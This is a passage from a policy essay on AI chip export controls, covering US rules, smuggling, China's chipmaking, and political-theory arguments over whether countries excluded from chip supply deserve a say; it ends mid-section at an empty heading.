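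Companies never had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, because the Trump administration announced two days before the deadline that it would rescind it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a law firm's summary, adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement.

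The one real attempt at a worldwide chip law collapsed within four months, but because of American politics, so it gives the dispersal view only limited support. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the pressure for repeal especially to American companies that wanted foreign customers. Complaints from India and Israel may have helped, but no foreign government could vote on the rule or veto it. If the president or the industry's view had been different, the middle countries could have remained under the rule for years.

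The Carnegie Endowment's analysis suggests that the allies might have more influence over a policy harsher than the AI Diffusion Rule. If Washington restricted chip sales to everyone, including its closest partners, Japan and the Netherlands might refuse to cooperate on chipmaking equipment, or might even lift their controls on China. The AI Diffusion Rule gave them little reason to do so because it put them in the favored group. The allies may therefore be a weaker check on rules that mainly bind other countries than on rules that hurt them.

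### Selling to China on conditions

In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, an improved version of the H100, to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau previously presumed it would refuse such sales, but now considers them case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

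Most of the conditions bind the exporter and protect American customers. The exporter may ship to China and Macau no more than half the volume of a chip that it has shipped to customers in the United States. Sales to China must not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so Washington is in effect giving American customers priority over Chinese ones for a Taiwanese company's production.

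An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must also test samples from each shipment there. By default, the bureau still refuses to let chips go to China directly from another country. The chips therefore have to go through the United States, which probably makes the fee easier to collect.

Some conditions concern what happens inside China. The buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited organizations cannot use the chips remotely. The exporter must give Washington a list of remote users who are based, or whose parent companies are based, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. Buyers must also promise not to disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without informing the US government, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. An applicant that cannot certify all this faces a presumption of refusal.

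These rules govern conduct, but they are less like legislation than the AI Diffusion Rule was. They apply only to buyers of certain chips, the bureau decides each case separately, and it expected only about 100 more applications a year. China is also better placed than most countries to reject the terms because it has its own chipmakers.

The rule is harder on Chinese companies outside China. If a Chinese company applies to buy H200s for a data center in Shanghai, the bureau will consider the application on its merits, but if the data center is in Malaysia, the bureau presumes it will refuse. Washington therefore decides whether the company can buy H200s for a data center that would operate under Malaysian law.

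The official reasons for the policy were national security and American industry. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Neither the announcement nor the published conditions concern the safety of the models that Chinese companies train on the chips.

### A model withdrawn

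The American measure that came closest to an AI safety rule applied to AI models rather than chips. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, officials feared that people could use one of the models, Claude Fable, for hacking and terrorism, and allowed its return only after Anthropic promised more safeguards.

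The order bound one American company and lasted 19 days, so in Austin's terms it was closer to a one-off command than to a general rule. But it may be part of something more general. Lawfare's analysis describes the government's wider dealings with AI companies as a licensing system in practice, even though the administration presents them as voluntary. If companies routinely hold back a model until officials are satisfied with its safeguards, they are following a rule, even if it is unwritten.

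The AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict other countries' online access to American models. The bureau reasoned in 2025 that people abroad could go without the largest data centers because they could still use the best models online. The government's action against Anthropic in 2026 interrupted that access too, which showed that a country that relies on American companies for AI can lose it even if it can still buy chips.

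### Bargaining country by country

Once the AI Diffusion Rule was gone, Washington could negotiate with each government separately. The Carnegie Endowment lists what Washington might ask for in return for chips, including lower tariffs, more military spending, less business with China, and looser regulation of American technology companies. For India, the possibilities included switching from Russian to American oil and gas.

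A government that accepted such a deal might have to change its own law, so a one-time bargain could have an effect similar to legislation. The bargain could also be less fair than a general rule. The AI Diffusion Rule at least published its caps and gave most middle-tier countries the same ones, whereas a country bargaining in private can't easily tell whether its neighbor got better terms.

The Carnegie Endowment doubts that Washington could negotiate chip deals on a large scale. The Biden administration spent months helping to arrange a deal between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, but never reached a broader agreement with the Emirati government. Dozens of such negotiations, along with thousands of license decisions, would probably overwhelm the officials responsible. Chip sales might then stall because of a paperwork backlog, harming outside states without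 any policy reason.

### Pax Silica

The supplier states would need a common text to make rules together. The closest they have is the Pax Silica Declaration, the founding document of an American-led group formed to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven signatories at its launch in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories.

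Pax Silica differs somewhat from the club that the legislature view describes, because it includes states outside the chip supply chain and leaves out Taiwan, where most AI chips come from. Only three of the first seven signatories were among the usual supplier states. The Netherlands took part in the launch and Taiwan attended as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. The Netherlands later joined. The members listed in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) include Argentina, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and the Philippines, but not Taiwan.

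The signatories of the Pax Silica declaration agree to strengthen supply chains and coordinate their economic security policies. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission's announcement that the EU had joined, mentions better coordination among trusted partners and new opportunities for European business. The encyclopedia article *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as non-binding and quotes the group's aim of reducing "coercive dependencies". Many outside states could apply that phrase to their own need for the members' chips.

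A member that ignored the Pax Silica declaration would not be breaking a treaty. As of March 2026, membership also came with no chip licensing rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) that month described Pax Silica as a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule because it promises trusted partners access to American technology. The declaration is general and may last, but it lacks the specific duties and penalties that would make it resemble a law.

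The San Francisco Declaration, which India signed with the United States and eight other countries in November 2026, went a little further. It aims to prevent the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. In *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, Combs (2026) lists the other eight signers as Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration creates five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions. The groups could eventually draft common export rules, and India and Qatar would then have a say in them that most buyers lack.

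Another Pax Silica text, a statement on AI opportunity that 35 countries signed in June 2026, deals directly with how countries should regulate AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The group's only statement on AI law therefore calls for less regulation, although people who support chip controls for safety reasons usually imagine supplier states pressing others to regulate AI more.

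### Security rules and safety rules

So far, no supplier state appears to have used its control over chips to impose AI safety rules abroad, such as requiring foreign developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, add safeguards or stop training above a certain size. Current chip measures mainly keep technology from rivals, protect American supply and earn money for the US government.

The AI Diffusion Rule came nearest to using control of chips to make rules about AI safety. The US Bureau of Industry and Security cited the danger that advanced models could help people make biological weapons. It argued that spreading the technology in stages would allow time to develop safety measures for each generation, and the rule required strong protection against the theft of model weights. People who worry about dangerous AI often share these aims. However, the rule did not require anyone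 to test a model or make it safer. An American company could train a model of any size at home and faced no new limit on selling access to it in most of the world. The rule mostly determined which countries would have powerful AI, and it affected how dangerous that AI would be only indirectly.

An agency that can require guards, staff vetting and audits in a foreign data center could fairly easily require model evaluations too, by adding a single paragraph to its terms. Supporters of compute governance can take this as evidence that their plan is practical. Critics can answer that the agency could add any other term just as easily, including ones unrelated to safety.

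### Chips that need permission to run

Supplier states lose most of their control over a chip once they deliver it. This would change if the chip needed a renewable license to run.

James Petrie describes a way to build one in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). In outline, it works like this:

1. The chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to a licensing authority.
2. If the authority approves, it returns a license for a certain amount of use. It signs the license with a secret cryptographic key.
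3. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key built into its circuits. Because the license answers that particular random number, the owner cannot reuse an old one.
4. The chip works until it has used up its allowance. It then blocks operations that it cannot do without, until a new license arrives.

The owner has the chip and can attack it, so Petrie proposes putting thousands of independent copies of the checking circuit on each one. A skilled laboratory might disable a single circuit, but disabling thousands without ruining the processor would be much harder. The circuits use standard components, so existing factories could make them.

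Suppose a country's AI chips last five years and it has equal numbers of every age. If suppliers stop selling to it, the country loses a fifth of its chips each year and still has 60 percent after two years. That may be long enough to find another source or wait for a new government in Washington. But if the chips run on 30-day licenses that suppliers stop renewing, the country loses the use of all of them within a month. Stockpiling would not help, since stored chips would need licenses too.

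Today a government has to refuse a sale to withhold chips, and someone has to defend that decision. With expiring licenses, the chips would stop working unless the authority kept renewing the licenses, so the supplier could cut them off by doing nothing. A bureaucratic delay, a cyberattack on the authority or the loss of its secret key could have the same effect as a deliberate punishment. One of the main questions for any proposal to give other countries a say is therefore who should hold the key, and whether several governments should share it.

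Petrie's off-switch would make conditions of sale much more like legislation. They would last for the life of the chip, and the penalty would follow almost automatically. But the authority could not use the switch to see what the chip was doing. To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, for example, officials would still need inspections, reports from the operator or hardware that measures use.

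A defender of chip controls could point out that outside states might also gain. The bureau capped sales to middle countries partly because it could not be sure where the chips would go. If it could switch off stolen or misused chips, it might allow many more sales. The buyer would have more chips but less secure control over them. A country that trusted the licensing authority might reasonably accept that, but one that expected a dispute with Washington probably would not.

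Ansari rates remote shutdown as still at the research stage. If serious work on it began now, and it took as long to develop and spread as the metering hardware in Ansari's review, it would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Most chips that outside states buy before then would keep running without anyone's permission.

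## Can excluded countries obtain or build chips another way?

The dispersal view and the legislature view both depend on supplier states being able to keep chips from a country that rejects their terms. Some people doubt that suppliers can do this for long, because companies smuggle chips or rent them abroad, China is learning to make its own, and getting the same results from AI takes less computing power each year. If they are right, centralization through chips is at most a temporary problem.

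### What China can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC manufactures most of them. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. But Nvidia sells millions of chips a year, and its best ones are considerably more powerful. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total output, measured in computing power, would fall from about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even though Huawei would make more chips every year.

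Memory may limit Huawei more than processors do. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which American rules have kept suppliers from selling to China since December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. That is enough for about 250,000 Ascend chips, less than half of Huawei's target. To meet the target, Huawei would have to draw on memory it stockpiled before the ban.

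China is probably furthest behind in lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML the US government believed one of the company's EUV machines could be operating in China, which ASML denied.

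In the meantime, Chinese factories rely on older machines. *ASML* (2026), from the Hungarian technology site HardverFokusz.hu, puts their purchases of these machines in 2024 and 2025 at about $13 billion and their stockpile at more than 300. The factories could probably keep expanding for some time after a ban on sales, although the stockpile would gradually wear out if servicing were banned.

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Ansari cites a similar assessment that Chinese models perform competitively within months of leading American releases.

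The short lag is better evidence that the controls have leaked than that China can do without American chips, because Chinese developers have used many of these chips, some of which they bought legally.

### How much gets through

The largest known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

Grunewald (2026) compiles the reported figures in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of them but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

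Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have legally entered mainland China since Washington began allowing those sales in December 2025. If the 50,000 chips did go to China, this one company supplied more chips than have entered under the licensing policy.

Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Bloomberg found that shipments continued afterward (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Corporate records also connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment, according to *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026).

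Megaspeed is only part of the trade. Two people who know the executive told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments to China of about 240,000 banned chips worth at least $7.5 billion. Megaspeed's figures may already include some of these chips. In customs records for 2024 and 2025, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz considers smuggling a possible explanation for the difference, though the data cannot prove it.

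Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Suppliers keep more power over the rented chips than the smuggled ones, because rented chips stay in data centers outside China, where a new rule can cut off Chinese customers. Renting was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company had its headquarters in China.

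The United States restricted remote access to advanced AI chips on November 19, 2026. A data center now needs an American license to use these chips if it provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments.

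Chinese AI companies had expected something like this. A week earlier, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that they were rushing to reserve computing power abroad, which they would have been unlikely to do if Huawei could meet their needs.

The leak therefore came partly from policy and partly from weak enforcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, cites reports that the Commerce Department delayed restrictions on Megaspeed for months before adding it and six other Southeast Asian companies and organizations to the Entity List on November 23. The controls have been porous, but serious enforcement could probably stop much of the renting and some of the smuggling.

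### Whether pressure shortens the control's life

Stricter enforcement might also make the controls lose their effect sooner. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy a reliable Dutch machine has little reason to risk its production on a new Chinese one. If Washington blocks the Dutch sale, the Chinese toolmaker gains a customer, money and experience.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made this argument against the MATCH Act in October 2026, when he told reporters that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology. Zhang (2026) reports his remarks in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the state-run Global Times that cites Reuters. Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026) adds that Dassen considers it unrealistic to stop China's progress by restricting eleven-year-old technology, and thinks the bill could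 speed up illegal copying of Western technology.

Dassen has an interest in ASML's sales to China, but others have reached similar conclusions. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while very lenient ones let evasion persist. In that model, the best controls are carefully enforced and not too costly for the companies that must comply.

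Defenders of the controls reply that China has long wanted its own chip industry and would pursue one anyway. EUV machines are hard to build even for a country determined to have them. Ansari quotes Belfield's judgment that diversion is small and that Chinese self-sufficiency is "years if not decades away". The claim about diversion looks doubtful after Megaspeed, but the claim about self-sufficiency is still plausible for the most advanced chips.

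Rhodium Group's scenarios help show how much time the controls might gain. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. In one scenario, the US government lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, it restricts renting, acts against smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses.

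| American policy | US lead in 2030 if China's chip output grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls produce a larger lead in both columns. But if they caused China's output to grow quickly instead of slowly, the lead in 2030 would be 5 times under either policy, so the extra restrictions would have gained nothing by then. They would still have widened the lead earlier. Rhodium Group puts the American lead in 2027 at 12 times under strict controls and 7 times under the more permissive policy.

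The value of those years depends on how fast AI advances. Rhodium Group describes an argument, which it associates with Anthropic and other supporters of tight controls, that AI may soon be able to build its own successors. A lead of even a few years could then be decisive. It might also let the United States slow its own development without being overtaken. If AI advances more gradually, a temporary lead is worth less, and the risk of creating a strong Chinese competitor matters more.

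Even temporary control of AI chips can centralize power. If outside states had to accept conditions on their AI industries between 2027 and 2032, their contracts, laws and data centers might still be built around those conditions long after another supplier appeared.

### Building the controls before the window closes

Supplier states could keep more of their power if meters or licenses built into the chips enforced those states' rules after delivery. Chipmakers would have little reason to add these mechanisms unless governments required them, and governments can require them almost everywhere only while few companies make advanced chips. Ansari argues that this period will last only about as long as it would take to build the technology.

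In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, Chinese factories and new ways of training models have eroded the suppliers' leverage by about 2032. In the optimistic scenario, the leverage lasts until about 2036. Since the hardware could hardly be widespread before mid-2032, suppliers might have anywhere from no time to about four years with both the technology and the leverage to insist on it. The 2032 and 2036 dates are rough because they come from scenarios, not a measured trend.

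Inspectors look for large data centers full of connected chips, so training spread across many sites could be harder to detect. Ansari cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion weights using computers on different continents. These models are small compared with those of the leading companies, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up. Developers can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or adapt an existing model using less than 1 percent of the computing its original training took. All these methods help a country short of chips, but imitating or adapting a model requires somebody else to have trained a good one first.

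### Doing more with fewer chips

The falling cost of AI also supports the view that controls expire. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes an Epoch AI study of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by an average of 47 percent per quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

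Suppose that a country can spend only a hundredth of what the leaders spend. It can match today's best results once their cost has fallen 100-fold. If *t* is the number of years this takes:

13ᵗ = 100, so t = ln 100 / ln 13 ≈ 4.61 / 2.56 ≈ 1.8 years

The answer depends on how fast the cost of reaching a given score falls. Epoch AI found that this cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches the score, at about 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other measurements for two mathematics tests, AIME 2024 and MATH 500.

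| Yearly fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Years until a hundredth of the budget is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | AIME 2024 | 3.9 |
| 4.7-fold | Epoch AI, two years after a score is first reached | 3.0 |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI, average | 1.8 |
| 24.5-fold | MATH 500 | 1.4 |

The leaders will keep advancing during that time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the group's recent findings, reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. If the leaders' spending on running models also quadrupled each year while the small country's stayed the same, they would be outspending it 1,600 to 1 after two years. The country would keep getting better AI, but it would need another 2.9 years (ln 1,600 / ln 13) to match the results the leaders had reached by that point, so it would fall further behind.

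These figures are for the cost of running models, not training them. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents. An excluded country gets that saving only if OpenAI lets it use the newer model or somebody releases a comparable one. The economist Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the leading models are also becoming cheaper to run, so a country that relies on older ones may not even have a price advantage.

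Falling costs therefore make it harder for a supplier to keep a country from using AI of a given quality. They have less effect on the supplier's power over who trains the best models, which is what most supporters of compute governance want to control.

### China can answer back

China can respond to chip controls with its own controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers use in magnets, polishing materials and many other products. China has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to Ruberry (2026), *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*.

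In April 2025 China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Within weeks Ford had to halt production at a Chicago factory because it could not get enough magnets. In late May the United States restricted sales of chip design software to China. China used its control over rare earths to regain access to the software, and the United States lifted the restriction in early July as part of a deal to resume rare earth shipments.

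That October, China announced much broader rules that closely resembled American ones. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese license to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. China would have reviewed applications involving advanced chips case by case. After Presidents Trump and Xi met on October 30, China suspended these rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended the Entity List to companies majority-owned by listed ones.

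This leverage could also be temporary. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) argues that the United States cannot make everything its chip industry needs, but that reserves and alternative suppliers could greatly reduce China's leverage. China may also have more to lose from a prolonged contest. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI research that found China more exposed than the United States to semiconductor supply chain disruptions. But China can obtain concessions without winning such a contest, as the reversal on design software showed.

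### The Gulf can bargain, and most others can rent

Although the Gulf states cannot make advanced chips or cut off a material that chipmakers need, they have money and energy, and Washington would rather they didn't turn to China. The United Arab Emirates pledged in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Two months later, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. About a fifth would go to the Emirati company G42, and the rest to American companies building data centers in the country.

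In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That is a large number for one company but far fewer than the leading American companies buy. The Gulf states can improve their terms by bargaining, but they still need Washington's permission for each stage.

Most other outside states have neither China's industry nor the Gulf's money. They can rent computing power or use models that others release, but both depend on decisions made abroad. For example, in the November 2026 rule, the United States cited the risk of diversion and added license requirements for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempted qualifying American companies there if the exporter reports the transaction. A Brazilian company building a data center in São Paulo may therefore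 need an American license for chips that a qualifying American competitor can bring into the city without one.

Released models offer more freedom, because nobody can take back a copy that a country has already downloaded. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models. A clinic in Kenya could use one without any AI chips. But Kenya would need a data center to offer such a model to millions of people, and it would get newer models only when a foreign company chose to release them.

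China could eventually become a second supplier of chips to these countries. But Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei was offering buyers in the Middle East and Southeast Asia only a few thousand older Ascend chips, and China itself is short of chips. The United States has also tried to deter buyers. In May 2025 its Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies that using certain Ascend chips could violate American export law, because the chips' makers had probably used American technology.

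### Unequal ways out

Political centralization depends partly on whether people can leave. Brazil and Kenya have fewer other ways to get chips than China does, so control of chips centralizes power over them much more, and the difference will grow if China's chip industry succeeds. The supplier states would then have much less control over China, their most capable rival, than over the countries least likely to build very dangerous AI.

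When the United States tightened its rules to keep chips from China, it also limited Brazil's and Malaysia's freedom to buy them. China can respond by building more of its own chips or restricting rare earth exports, but Brazil and Malaysia have no comparable way to make the United States reconsider.

China's success would help other excluded countries only if it had chips to spare and sold them on better terms. With two competing suppliers, a buyer could to some extent play one against the other, as many countries did with American and Soviet aid during the Cold War. But China might attach its own conditions, such as support for its foreign policy or the use of its cloud companies. And if the United States and China agreed to control chips together, as in Plan A, other countries could no longer avoid the controls by buying from China.

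## Do countries outside the club have to consent?

The complaint that supplier states would rule other countries without their consent is an argument with three premises:

- Anyone subject to a rule-making power is entitled to a say in how it works.
- Chip controls make outside states subject to such a power.
- Outside states have no say in the controls.

If all of these are true, the controls wrong outside states even when the rules themselves are sensible.

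Countries can have a say in chip rules without consenting to them, just as someone who votes against a tax and loses has had a say but has not consented to the tax. If the rules needed the consent of all 193 members of the United Nations, and each member independently had a 99 percent chance of agreeing, the rules would pass only 14 percent of the time (0.99¹⁹³). Giving a government a say also does not necessarily give its people one. If Vietnam's government could vote on the rules, the Vietnamese people would still not have a say, because they cannot vote that government out.

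The premise that outside states have no say is nearly true. Their citizens could comment on the AI Diffusion Rule, and Gulf governments have bargained over terms of sale, but no outside state can vote on an American export rule or overturn one. The other two premises are harder to settle.

### Who is entitled to a say

Under traditional international law, states have to follow only the rules they have accepted. The Permanent Court of International Justice said so in 1927, in a dispute between France and Turkey over a collision at sea. So if the supplier states signed a treaty on AI safety, it would impose no duties on Brazil or any other state that hadn't joined.

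The same principle lets the suppliers keep their chips. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not break the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. It observed that a country may stop trading with another unless it has promised to continue. Most countries have made such a promise by joining the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules forbid most export bans but make an exception for essential security interests. When China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, the United States answered that national security was not a matter for the WTO to judge.

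International law also accepts consent that a country gives under heavy economic pressure. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state signs it under threat of military force. Developing countries wanted the convention to cover economic and political pressure too, but Western governments objected, and the conference only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. So if Brazil signed an AI treaty because it had no other way to get chips, its consent would probably be valid.

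Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, reject state consent as a test of who may make international rules. Many governments violate their own citizens' rights, so their consent cannot make an agreement legitimate, and requiring every state's agreement would give tyrannies a veto. Even a democracy's consent means little if the country is weak and would suffer badly by staying out. Their example is the WTO, which a small trading country can hardly refuse to join.

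A broader principle, which political theorists call the all-affected principle, comes from the Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. The philosopher Robert Goodin gave its best-known modern defense in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), which *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2016) explains and tries to make usable. Goodin argues that nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until it has been made, and the result depends on who takes part. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, might affect, which comes close to giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything".

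Goodin would accept a narrower version that counts only probable effects, but that would still include a great many people. Since a worldwide vote on everything is impractical, Goodin proposes two substitutes. The better one is a limited world government that would hear appeals from people affected by states where they cannot vote. The other is international law requiring states to compensate such people.

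Koenig-Archibugi thinks the principle is less demanding than it looks, because earlier decisions limit what later ones can do. In a child labor project he studied in northern India, international debate had defined the problem, governments had given the task to the International Labour Organization, and officials and donors had designed the project before anyone carried it out in a village. Each step left fewer choices to make and fewer people whom those choices could affect.

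Chip controls could work the same way. If a worldwide body limited the controls to AI that might cause a catastrophe, most people would have no stake in later decisions, such as which laboratory tests the chips. At present no such body has set limits, so a single American rule can affect almost anyone.

In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Mark Warren argues that a person's claim to a say in a decision is stronger the more it affects their ability to develop and govern their own life. Losing access to education therefore counts far more than failing to get a seat at a new film. By this standard, a country that wanted chips for its schools and hospitals would have a stronger claim than one that wanted them for video games.

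*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that people who use the principle to argue for global democracy do not say clearly enough what is wrong with affecting someone. A baker who opens a better shop may ruin the baker next door, but does not owe that neighbor a vote on whether to open it. Likewise, a supplier's refusal to sell may be bad for a buyer without wronging it.

In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, a paper on immigration, the political theorist Abizadeh (2008) avoids this difficulty by basing the right to a say on coercion. Abizadeh argues that democracies have to justify their use of force to everyone they use it against. Border controls use force against foreigners as well as citizens, so foreigners are entitled to take part in deciding how borders work.

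Coercion matters in this argument because it takes away a person's independence, which Abizadeh, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, treats as part of autonomy. A slave with a generous master may have many good options but still lives under someone else's will. Good laws alone don't restore independence, since an enlightened autocrat could issue them. The people subject to the laws must also be able to see themselves as their authors.

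Abizadeh argues that the membership of a democracy is in principle open to everyone, because a vote cannot settle who belongs to the people when somebody must first settle who may vote. This is a reply to the objection that a democracy is the self-government of a particular people, which may decide for itself whom to admit. On Abizadeh's view, states could control their own borders only if institutions that included foreigners had authorized them to. By the same reasoning, five governments could not authorize themselves to run chip controls and would need authority from a body such as a world assembly.

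Suppose the United States stops selling AI chips to data centers in Brazil. Under the state-consent test, nobody in Brazil has a claim unless Washington had promised to keep selling. Under the all-affected principle, Brazilian hospitals have a claim, as do Angolans who use Brazilian software and anyone a dangerous Brazilian model might harm. Under the coercion principle, only people the United States threatens to punish have a claim, such as exporters, shippers and would-be smugglers, and that excludes most Brazilians.

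### Preventing and coercing

The claim that chip controls subject other countries to a rule-making power is disputed in a similar way. In *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), the philosopher David Miller replied to Abizadeh by distinguishing coercion from prevention. Coercion forces people to do a particular thing, while prevention stops them from doing one thing but leaves them free to do others. *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration* (Mendoza 2020) notes that Miller applies this distinction to immigrants other than refugees. A country that keeps such a person out still leaves them free to live elsewhere.

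Most chip controls look like prevention in this sense. A company that cannot buy Nvidia's best processor may still buy an older one, rent computing power or start a different business.

Abizadeh answered in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010) that laws against murder also forbid one thing and leave many others open. If preventive laws needed no democratic justification, a government could write most of its criminal code without asking the voters. Miller had given the example of Jane, who tells Peter she won't join him for dinner if he picks a certain Thai restaurant. That does not coerce him, but a credible threat to kill him for going there would, however many other restaurants he could still choose.

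Abizadeh has the stronger argument in this exchange over borders, but force plays a much smaller part in export controls. Border guards may seize a person who tries to enter. A Brazilian company that an American firm refuses to supply faces no violence if it accepts the refusal, and only a few people, such as smugglers, risk prison. Abizadeh's principle is therefore a weak basis for claiming that outside states must have a say whenever a supplier refuses to sell.

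Miller's account may help those states more, because Miller accepts that prevention needs democratic justification if it leaves people without an adequate range of good options. So a refusal to sell that is harmless today might need such justification later, if AI became as necessary as electricity and the buyer had no other source.

In *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, James accepts Abizadeh's point about threats but denies that a state's laws threaten everyone on earth. He cycles past a maximum-security prison near his home, but its rules would bind him only if he visited. A Zambian who has never thought of moving to the United States is in a similar position with American border law.

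James also thinks people are entitled to a democratic say only if they are subject to a state's coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. A tourist needs no vote, but a long-term immigrant should have one. A foreign company that buys a few American chips is more like the tourist. A country has a claim more like the immigrant's if its hospitals, banks and ministries all run on American chips, under conditions that last as long as the chips do.

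### Dependence as domination

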